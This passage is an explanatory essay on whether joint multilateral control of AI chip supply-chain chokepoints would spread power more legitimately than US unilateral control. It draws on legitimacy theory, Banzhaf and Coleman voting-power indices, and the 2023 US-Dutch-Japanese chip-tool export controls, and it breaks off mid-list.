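# Multilateral and international control of AI chip and cloud chokepoints as an answer to concentrated power

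## The supply chain for AI chips and the case against one-country control

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, installed by the tens of thousands in data centres. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Very few firms can make the chips, even fewer can make the machines that print them, and a small group of cloud companies owns much of the compute and rents it out. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few providers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Since 2018 the United States has used several chokepoints to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, from China.

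Multilateral control would put these decisions in the hands of several states instead of one. Its supporters expect that this would give people subject to the decisions better reason to accept them and would spread power over AI beyond the United States. But a group of rich allies might share power quite evenly among its members and still give people elsewhere no reason to accept its decisions.

### From design software to the data centre

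Engineers design AI chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm headquartered in the United States. Most AI chip designs come from the American company Nvidia, which sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used to train and run most large AI models. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at about 88 per cent, a figure that dates from 2024.

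Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The foundry uses a lithography machine to project the pattern of each layer onto a silicon wafer with ultraviolet light. Foundries use both deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, whose shorter wavelength prints finer features. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, says ASML supplies almost all lithography machines of any kind, though Nikon and Canon of Japan still sell some of the less advanced ones. Späth also reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built a copy of an EUV machine. As of June 2026, it was unclear whether the copy fully worked.

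Before and after each exposure, other machines lay down films a few atoms thick (deposition) and cut the printed pattern into them (etching). Each wafer repeats this cycle dozens of times. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the leading makers of these tools. China has been a large customer of American firms, which shipped it $6.8 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

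The foundry is usually TSMC, in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 per cent for SMIC of China, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes chips of every grade, down to the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. For the most advanced chips, Späth puts TSMC's share at 92 per cent, but that estimate rests on sources from 2021 and 2024. Intel and Samsung have since brought out chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation, both in early 2026 and ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Customers who want to leave TSMC still have few alternatives, because advanced capacity for AI chips remains short across the industry, as TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49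 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) notes.

AI processors are of little use without high-bandwidth memory beside them. This memory consists of stacked chips made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a single base. TSMC is also strong in packaging. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, gives a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month for TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, and expects overflow orders to go to other packagers.

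According to Späth, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by GPU cluster performance, while China has 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. Private firms held 80 per cent of world capacity in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60 per cent of the general cloud market, according to Ereli's 2024 figure, and many governments and companies outside the United States depend on them for any large amount of compute.

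The United States is strongest at the two ends of the chain, design and cloud, and shares the lead in tools. Its partners control most of fabrication, lithography and memory. China also holds a chokepoint because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which chips and other electronics require.

### Licences and the reach of American law

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses it. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item may be "subject to" the regulations, meaning that BIS has authority over it, and still need no licence for a given sale. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers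 a risk to American security or foreign policy. Sales to them need licences that sales to other buyers in the same country may not.

Much then depends on how BIS reviews the applications. It nearly always rejects them under a presumption of denial, but may approve them under case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China, on conditions that included enough supply for American buyers. The law firm Pillsbury traces the change to President Trump's announcement the month before that such sales could go ahead in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government.

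American export controls matter more because they extend to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over such an item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product of that technology or software. The rule has several versions, each with its own limits on the destination, buyer or use. Most also cover only certain kinds of item, but some of those aimed at firms on the Entity List cover any item made with the specified technology, software or equipment, however ordinary. Nearly every advanced chip factory contains American tools, so in principle a chip that a Taiwanese firm makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a licence from Washington. In 2020 BIS used the rule to stop foundries anywhere from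 making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Separately, foreign goods generally fall under the regulations if controlled American components exceed 25 per cent of their value, but for some advanced chipmaking tools bound for China a single American chip is enough, subject to exclusions.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, supplied the theory that most writers on this subject now use. They argue that large networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it against everyone else, either by watching what flows through, which they call the panopticon effect, or by cutting others off, the chokepoint effect. They were arguing against a more hopeful view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that mutual economic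 dependence limits coercion.

A state with a hub in its territory can exploit it only if it also has domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. Their two main cases differ on this point. In financial messaging, the system banks use to instruct each other to move money, the United States and its allies could both monitor traffic and exclude others, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic without anybody's consent, but it had no domestic institution through which it could demand that other states be cut off.

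As in the banking case, the hubs of the AI chip supply chain lie in several countries, and exclusion works best when their governments act together. But the foreign direct product rule is the kind of institution Farrell and Newman describe, and it gives Washington a way to proceed when the others do not agree. Even without invoking the rule, American officials have leverage over ASML, whose machines contain critical American parts. Späth describes Washington threatening to withhold those parts to press the Dutch government to refuse licences.

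The United States does not control the AI chip supply chain alone, but it has more ways than anyone else to make the other countries that hold chokepoints act, and to punish them if they refuse. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that the usual picture is too focused on the United States, because middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China) have leverage at different points in the chain. As an example of leverage weakening with use, Liu cites Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers. Späth accepts that the United States, the EU, China and Taiwan depend on one another but calls the dependence asymmetric, because the Netherlands relies on the United States for its security as well as for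 components. That seems the better reading of the Dutch case, since a country has less leverage than its market share suggests if it dares not use it against the United States, which uses such leverage the most.

### The complaint

The case against one-country control starts from an argument in favour of governing AI through compute at all. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to take back. Compute is physical, and it has four properties that help a regulator:

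- It is detectable, since large training runs need thousands of chips in big, power-hungry buildings.
- It is excludable: a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a few firms can carry out a rule that binds many.

Control of compute could therefore spare ordinary users from mass surveillance. A government policing large chip purchases would deal with a few hundred companies, whereas one policing the uses of AI would have to look at what millions of people type into their computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, and they would exempt consumer hardware. The argument holds for rules on sales and on very large training runs. It is weaker when regulators ask cloud companies to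 report what their customers are computing, which is why Sastry and colleagues list privacy among the risks. It may weaken further with time, since a given level of AI ability needs less compute every year and could fall below any threshold aimed at industrial users, even if the most capable models keep needing more.

Even if the privacy argument succeeds, the concentration that makes compute easy to govern also lets whoever controls the chokepoints decide who gets compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that central authority over compute could entrench existing inequalities, help to suppress dissent and invite powerful companies to capture the regulator. Without governments, Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies would decide alone who gets compute, so the power would still be concentrated.

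The governments and companies that control the AI chip supply chain answer to their own voters and shareholders. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The two governments struck this bargain over their own interests, and the US gave up a control it had justified on national security grounds. The checks on such deals are also domestic. When the US government arranged in August 2025 to take 15 per cent of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China, the Congressional Research Service pointed Congress to the clause of the US Constitution that forbids taxes on exports, but buyers in countries such as Indonesia or Kenya have no comparable clause to invoke.

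US export rules for AI chips affect people everywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy advanced chips freely, most other countries faced ceilings on the computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Most governments in the middle tier had no vote on either decision.

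How much this harms them is disputed. Späth argues that most states can manage with free, downloadable models, which have tended to catch up with the best closed ones within months. Ereli is more worried, but still finds that the poorest countries are held back by a lack of electricity, capital and engineers before licensing becomes the obstacle. A fairer licensing system would change little for them in the near term. The complaint applies best to states that have the money and the power stations and need only the chips: India, the Gulf monarchies, and much of Europe and South-East Asia.

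The case against one-country control also depends on a moral premise that its supporters do not always state, that people subject to a power should have some say in it. A defender of American controls can reply that no country owes its products to foreigners, and that every export law affects people who cannot vote on it. This reply is strong for a chip designed in California and sold from there, but much weaker for a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese chip that falls under American law because an American tool was used somewhere in its production.

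### Holding the gate jointly

The proposed remedy is to keep the controls on chokepoints but change who exercises them. Under fully joint control, no single state can make decisions about a chokepoint alone or block the others from making them. Whether this would make the decisions more legitimate requires separate tests, but the definition already helps sort the available arrangements, which come in three forms.

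Coordinated national controls are the loosest arrangement. A few willing states adopt similar rules, each under its own law, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have done for chipmaking tools. Each can tighten its rules or withdraw on its own, so this is closer to cooperation than to shared control. Consensus regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which a wide group of states agrees on common lists of arms and sensitive technology, are somewhat tighter because no member can add an item to the list alone. But any member can block an addition, which the definition also rules out, and national governments still decide on licenses. No international agency for AI chips exists, but one could meet the definition in full if its members gave it powers of its own and a voting rule without vetoes.

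## How to tell whether joint control spreads power

Whether joint control makes decisions more legitimate is a separate question from whether it spreads power. Political philosophers have developed standards for the first, and a small branch of mathematics helps with the second by providing ways to calculate how much influence a vote carries under a given rule. Neither was developed for export licences, so both need some adapting.

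An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if most people believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) set out to find a standard for the normative sense, which is also the one at issue here. A data-centre company in Malaysia may obey American licence conditions because otherwise it will get no more chips. That is prudent, but it leaves open whether Washington has any right to set the conditions. If Washington has that right, the company has a reason to follow a rule even when it would have written a different one. Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice, since people who disagree about how to distribute chips fairly may still need a common body to decide.

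### Participation, procedure and results

Much of the vocabulary comes from arguments over the European Union, which also makes rules that bind people across borders. In 1999 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy when the people they bind have a say in making them, directly or through representatives, and output legitimacy when they solve the problem. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between. It is high when officials answer for their decisions, outsiders can see how officials reached them, and affected groups get a hearing.

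For a chip licence, input means which governments vote and whom they represent. Procedure covers whether a refused buyer learns the reason, whether the criteria are public and whether anyone independent hears an appeal. Results are good if the control keeps chips from the uses it targets without burdening everyone else much more than necessary. They are harder to judge, because the public can see little evidence of a weapons programme that never got its chips.

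Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on results for its legitimacy, because Europeans lacked the collective identity that participation requires. The members and customers of a chip agency would have even less of a collective identity. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, calls good procedure indispensable but no substitute for results or participation. A full explanation helps a refused buyer more than a form letter does, but the buyer still had no say if nobody on the deciding body represents the buyer's country.

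### Why signatures are not enough

Buchanan and Keohane argue that a treaty body is not legitimate merely because its members signed the treaty. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Weak democracies do have legitimacy, but they often sign because staying out would harm them too much, as with the World Trade Organization, and such consent is hardly voluntary. A country whose new data centres depend on Nvidia chips would be in the same position if a chip agency offered it terms.

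Their other objection bears directly on a club of rich allies. Democratic governments answer to their own voters, so an institution that depends on their consent may serve those voters well at the expense of everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. They do not ask for a world democracy, because no worldwide public exists that could run one. They add three conditions:

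- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. Refusing a country advanced chips rarely does that by itself. Selling them might, if members kept supplying a government that used them to hunt down dissidents.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide something that feasible alternatives do not. For chips the obvious alternative is the United States acting alone, so a joint body would have to do better than that, with fewer leaks, say, or fewer pointless refusals.
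- Institutional integrity: its conduct must roughly match its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the 1990s relaxed enforcement for countries with powerful patrons.

Trading away a security control, as Washington did with chip-design software, would count against a joint body on the last of these conditions but would not be decisive. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them.

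Outsiders can rarely check the conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also require the institution to give public reasons for its important decisions and to release enough information for others to test those reasons. They compare an institution that refuses with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer has good reason to distrust the seller even without knowing what is wrong with the car. Critics must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who holds the institution to account, because an institution can be highly accountable to only a few members, as the World Bank has long been to its largest donors.

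This requirement is hard to apply to export control, because refusals often rest on intelligence about a buyer or on a company's trade secrets. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm and ask only for a very strong presumption in its favour, which seems to allow a licensing body to withhold the evidence in a particular case. It is harder to see why the body would need to hide its criteria, its voting record or the number of applications it refuses from each country.

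### Power held in reserve

A buyer who receives every licence may still have a complaint. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere in it without your permission or control. On this view, a people under a benevolent colonial governor are unfree even if the governor never harms them, because their good treatment depends on the governor's goodwill.

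Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, argues that whole peoples can be dominated by other states, multinational companies and international agencies, including agencies that states set up by treaty. Interference includes military force, economic sanctions, threats to keep a country out of an important agreement, and anything else that removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. Pettit's rough test is whether the representatives of different countries can talk straight to one another, with none of them forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". A joint chip agency could fail this test as badly as the US Commerce Department. Moving a power to a new office helps the people subject to it only if they have some way to check that office.

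Pettit would protect only the choices that all peoples can exercise at once. This rules out harming others, and states would have to settle the exact list through long debate. It is unclear whether buying a lithography machine belongs on the list, because a purchase needs a willing seller. The complaint is stronger when the Netherlands wants to sell, India wants to buy and the United States forbids the sale, because the American veto takes an option away from both.

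Theorists also dispute which states can complain of being dominated. Pettit objects to the domination of a state only because it weakens citizens' control over their state, so his argument doesn't apply where citizens have no such control. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges the view that only representative states have a valid claim. If Pettit is right, a Gulf monarchy that cannot get chips has no grievance of this kind, and neither does the Chinese government, though people in both countries suffer the effects.

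### One arrangement, different verdicts

Suppose that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan set up a common licensing office. Each has one vote, and two votes decide. The office publishes its criteria, explains its refusals and catches most smuggling. It shares power evenly among its members, and its procedure and results are good. But an Indian chipmaker has no say in it because India has no vote, so for Indians the office fails on input. Whether it also dominates them depends on whether it can refuse Indian buyers unchecked. If an independent panel that India helps to choose can overturn refusals, the office no longer has that power, even though Indians still cannot vote.

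Suppose instead that every country has a vote, the office meets in private, and it can refuse a sale only if all members agree. Participation by states could hardly be wider, but refused buyers would get no explanation, and there would be almost none of them, since any country could block a refusal. People who think the controls prevent something dangerous would call this a failure, while those who think the controls mainly protect American firms might prefer it to the first office. Part of the disagreement about joint control is therefore about whether the controls do any good.

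### How much a vote is worth

The number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to its power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, suspected this and worried that large states would have more influence in Congress than their numbers implied. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the history from Martin to Lionel Penrose, who devised a proper measure in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. The lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work.

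The usual version is now named after Banzhaf. A winning coalition is any combination of members whose votes would carry a motion, and a member is decisive in that coalition if the motion would fail without its vote. A member's share of voting power is the number of winning coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

*Calculating Power*, a textbook section on the index, gives an example with three voters who hold 6, 3 and 2 votes and need 8 to pass anything. The largest voter needs one of the others, and either will do, but the two smaller voters cannot reach 8 together. The largest is therefore decisive in three coalitions and the others in one each, which gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the power. The third voter has as much power as the second despite holding fewer votes.

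The same arithmetic applies to chipmaking tools. Immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan both make them. If a foreign factory needs one such machine and would accept it from either firm, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments may each have a say. Each can answer yes or no, so there are eight possible combinations of answers.

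If either supplier state, the Netherlands or Japan, can permit a sale alone, the two split the voting power equally and the United States has none. If American permission is also necessary, the United States is in the position of the voter with 6 votes in the textbook example. It needs agreement from either one of the other two, so it has 60 per cent of the power and they have 20 per cent each. If all three must agree, or if any two are enough, each has a third. The buyer has no voting power in any of these cases, and attending the discussions without a vote would not change that.

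The last two rules show a weakness of the index. They differ greatly but produce identical shares, because shares must add up to 100 per cent however much or little the group can do. Felsenthal and Machover blame this on a confusion between two ideas of power, a share of a fixed prize and influence over what a group decides. Influence can be measured instead by how often a state's vote would settle the matter if the others voted at random. This happens half the time when any two states suffice, but only a quarter of the time when all three must agree.

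### The power to stop and the power to start

The sociologist James Coleman had a better tool for this. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it, and both from the ability of the whole group to act. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the formulas. Let d be the number of coalitions in which a member is decisive, and w the number of winning coalitions out of the 2^n possible ones among n members. Then:

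- power to prevent = d / w
- power to initiate = d / (2^n − w)
- power of the group to act = w / 2^n

A member's power to prevent is the share of successful motions it could have defeated by changing its vote. Its power to initiate is the share of failed motions it could have passed by changing its vote. The results below are for the immersion DUV machine, where the "action" is permitting a sale, and each set of three figures is in the order United States, Netherlands, Japan.

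| Who must say yes | Share of voting power | Outcomes in which the sale goes ahead | Power to prevent the sale | Power to initiate the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either supplier | 0%, 50%, 50% | 6 of 8 | 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| United States and either supplier | 60%, 20%, 20% | 3 of 8 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Any two of the three | a third each | 4 of 8 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| All three | a third each | 1 of 8 | 1 each | 1/7 each |

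An American veto leaves the Netherlands' power to prevent a sale unchanged at 1/3. It cuts the Netherlands' power to bring one about from 1 to 1/5, because the Dutch can no longer approve a sale without American consent.

The table also shows whether control is fully joint under each rule. A member whose power to initiate is 1 can act alone, and a member whose power to prevent is 1 can block alone. Control is fully joint only if every member is below 1 on both measures. Of these four rules, only two-out-of-three meets that condition.

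Everything so far assumes that a sale needs permission. Suppose instead that sales are free unless the members unanimously agree to impose a control. The Banzhaf index is the same under both rules, a third for each of the three states, because, as Macmillan's *The Banzhaf Model* explains, every case in which a member's yes is decisive is matched by one in which its no is decisive. But the buyer is much better off under the second rule. When all three states must agree to permit a sale, it goes ahead in one outcome out of eight, and any state can stop it alone. When all three must agree to forbid it, it goes ahead in seven outcomes out of eight, and a state that wants to stop it has a power of only 1/7 to do so.

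The effect of a consensus rule therefore depends on what happens when members don't agree. The strictest member gets its way if the default is refusal, and the most permissive one does if the default is free trade. Leech repeats Coleman's example of farmers beside a stream, where any one of them can decide to pollute it but stopping the pollution takes a collective decision. Suppliers of chipmaking tools are in a similar position when each sets its own rules, because one willing seller is enough to undo the others' restraint.

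The gap between a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate it grows quickly as members are added. In a body of 42 members, the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, unanimity gives each member a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/(2^42 − 1), or about one in 4.4 trillion. These figures describe the voting rule alone, treating each vote as a coin toss, and under that rule a member's vote is useful almost only for blocking. In practice, large bodies do reach unanimous decisions, because their members talk beforehand and often want similar things. Still, Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's voting rules had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlarging it made matters worse. A related rule of thumb in the study of international cooperation is that the least enthusiastic party sets the limit of what a group can do, though Hovi and Sprinz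 argue in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that this does not always hold.

A veto can work against even the state that demands it. In the negotiations that created the IMF, the United States was due to hold 33 per cent of the votes and asked for a four-fifths majority on major decisions, so that none could pass without its consent. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He pointed out that the American rule would hinder changes the United States wanted as much as it would help to stop those it disliked. The Americans insisted because they did not trust the new institutions. Leech calculates that at the 85 per cent threshold for the IMF's special decisions, the five largest members have close to zero power on every measure, except that the United States has total power to prevent a decision.

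Washington would probably want a veto in a chip agency for the same reason, but Keynes's warning would matter less there. If the United States could not get a control through the agency, it might still impose the control under its own law, unless it had given up that right.

Middle powers must also choose whether to vote alone or as a bloc. Coleman's method, which Leech also describes, calculates a state's influence through a bloc by multiplying its power inside the bloc by the bloc's power in the wider body. Suppose the Dutch seat in the two-out-of-three office became a European one, with the Netherlands, Germany and France deciding by majority how to use it. The Dutch vote would settle the bloc's position half the time, and the bloc's vote would settle the office's decision half the time, so Dutch influence would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Germany and France would each rise from 0 to 1/4. Power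 would be spread more widely, but the Dutch, who have the machines, would have a good reason to refuse the change.

### What the vote count leaves out

These measures treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. The assumption suits a study of the rules, since each member has the right to vote either way, and Coleman was clear that the results do not predict behaviour. Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, think that leaving out what governments want makes the indices misleading. They take a council of seven governments with one vote each, where five votes pass a measure. There are 21 possible groups of five, and the standard index gives each government a seventh of the power. Then they line the governments up from least to most favourable to European integration. A proposal that suits the fourth and the sixth will also suit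 the fifth, so only the three groups of five neighbours can form. The three governments in the middle belong to all three groups, while the governments at either end belong to one.

Suppose three governments vote on chip sales, and the United States always wants the tightest controls. If two votes were enough, whichever of the other two governments is closer to the US position would decide, and the United States would have less than a third of the influence despite its equal vote. If all three had to permit each sale, the same preference would let the United States decide every case. Garrett and Tsebelis also stress the power to make proposals that others find hard to amend. In a chip agency, that power would probably go to the government with the most export-control staff and the best intelligence on buyers, whatever the voting rule.

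Other kinds of leverage do not show up in the votes. ASML makes nearly all immersion DUV machines, so Nikon could not replace it for many customers, and the Dutch decision matters more than the Japanese one even where the index gives each country 50 per cent. But if a Dutch minister votes against a sale because Washington might withhold parts that ASML needs, the United States has made the decision, even though the vote is counted as Dutch. A member can also gain this kind of influence by paying for the agency's inspectors or lending to a government whose vote it wants. By Pettit's standard, both the threat and the money are interference because they attach a penalty to one of the options, even if nobody carries out the threat.

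A member's ability to leave the body, or to act outside it, may matter most. Suppose the United States joins the office in which any two of the three states can permit a sale, but keeps its foreign direct product rule. If the Netherlands and Japan outvote it to permit a sale, the United States can still forbid the sale under its own law. A sale therefore needs American support and at least one other vote. Under that rule, the United States has 60 per cent of the voting power and the others have 20 per cent each, although the treaty gives all three an equal vote. If the office votes to impose a control but a supplier such as Japan can withdraw and keep selling, the control binds only the other two states, unless the United States also uses its own law to stop the Japanese sales.

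## How the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate chip-tool controls

Since January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated their national controls on chipmaking tools through an unpublished understanding. They have no common licensing office, and the United States has kept the foreign direct product rule in reserve.

### From EUV machines to the October 2022 rules

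The Dutch government could keep EUV machines out of China under existing rules. EU law follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, which includes lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, so exporters already needed a licence. In 2019 the government stopped granting licences for China, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States had pressed for such refusals, as Späth describes.

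Immersion DUV machines work at exactly 193 nanometres, so the wavelength test did not cover them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the Netherlands and Japan join the United States in refusing China both kinds of machine. The commission hoped this would also make it harder for Chinese factories to repair or replace their existing machines.

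BIS imposed its controls on 7 October 2022, before the allies had agreed. It listed 11 types of tool that are used only to make advanced chips and for which CSIS saw no foreign substitute. Licence applications to supply these tools to Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. BIS also cut off general-purpose tools to any Chinese factory making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, short-term memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. SMIC's 14-nanometre factories therefore lost access to ordinary American tools that its 28-nanometre factories could still buy.

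According to CSIS, the United States moved alone because Chinese firms were buying tools as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because American officials wanted to show allies that the United States would bear costs first. The risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms would take the sales that American firms gave up. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American tools by itself, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

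### The understanding of January 2023

President Biden brought up immersion lithography machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch later that month. Japan also joined the deal. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details remained open.

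CSIS's sources confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and stop their companies from selling China the kinds of tools that American firms no longer could. CSIS had to infer the rest of the agreement from each country's industry and laws. It attributed the secrecy mainly to fear of Chinese retaliation.

On 14 February a reporter asked Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, about the reported agreement, noting that China accounted for a third of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales. Nishimura replied that Japan had not decided whether to tighten tool controls, according to the trade ministry (METI) transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Just over six weeks later METI published a draft list of 23 types of tool.

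Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. Nishimura said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind", according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. The BBC's *US-China chip war* reports that he also told reporters the move was not coordinated with the American restrictions. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament on 8 March only that the government had talked with "international partners". Few people were misled, and the headline of Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) describes the Japanese rules as made with exports to China in mind. The vagueness may have softened China's response, but it also spared both governments from publicly defending their decision to treat Chinese factories differently from others.

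### Three legal routes to similar lists

Of the three countries, the United States gives its government the most legal freedom to impose export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can control goods that appear on no international list, for broad reasons of national security and foreign policy.

The Netherlands is subject to an EU regulation that sets a common list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Member states can also control goods that aren't on the list. Article 4 covers those that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, while Article 9 covers unlisted goods more generally, if a state acts for public security or human rights. CSIS expected the Dutch to use Article 4, and thought American officials kept stressing China's nuclear and missile programmes partly to remind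 the Dutch of that option.

The Dutch chose the broader Article 9. A Dutch decree lets the trade minister apply it by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament. The minister must notify the European Commission and the other member states, and those states may then apply the same control. In the Dutch government's March letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), Schreinemacher noted that no state had yet used this option to copy another's control and that few had reason to, since few make such tools. She would have preferred a control agreed through Wassenaar, but expected Russia to block it.

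The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) took effect on 1 September 2023 and requires a licence to export listed chipmaking tools to any destination outside the EU. The original list included lithography machines, some deposition equipment, and pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off EUV masks. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards.

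Two numbers determined whether the order covered a DUV machine. One is the smallest feature the machine can print, which the order calculates as follows:

smallest feature = wavelength × 0.25 / numerical aperture

The formula multiplies the light's wavelength by 0.25 and divides by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The control applies if the result is 45 nanometres or less, so a machine with 193-nanometre light is covered only if its aperture is at least 193 × 0.25 / 45, or about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the formula covers immersion machines, which have water under the lens, but not "dry" ones. The Wassenaar list has the same 45-nanometre limit, but CSIS calculated that the list's version of the formula covered only EUV machines.

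The other number is overlay, which measures how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with the one beneath it. The 2023 order covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which were ASML's NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It did not cover ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which were slightly less precise.

In Japan, METI only had to amend an ordinance under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, not the act itself or the cabinet order beneath it. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023) reports that the change took effect on 23 July 2023 and raised the number of controlled types of chipmaking tool from 10 to 33. The additions include etching, deposition and cleaning tools as well as lithography machines. Japan used the same 0.25 formula as the Dutch but no overlay test,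 so its list covered older immersion machines more than a year before the Dutch list did, though the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all such machines.

Japanese exporters need a licence to ship the listed tools to any destination. For trusted destinations, a company with good internal controls can get a bulk licence that covers many shipments. Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* counts 42 countries and territories with a simpler procedure, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. For China, an exporter needs either a licence for each shipment or a special bulk licence limited to one established customer. The rule's wording doesn't single out any country, but Japan's trade ministry, METI, can still be much stricter with China.

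### One application for an immersion machine

If ASML wants to sell an NXT:2050i to a chipmaker in China, it applies to Dutch Customs and names the buyer, the end user and the final destination. Customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. Before applying, an exporter can file a trial application using the form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs administration.

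The trade minister is responsible for the decision. In her letter, Schreinemacher set out three aims against which the government would judge each application:

- keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies in the long term
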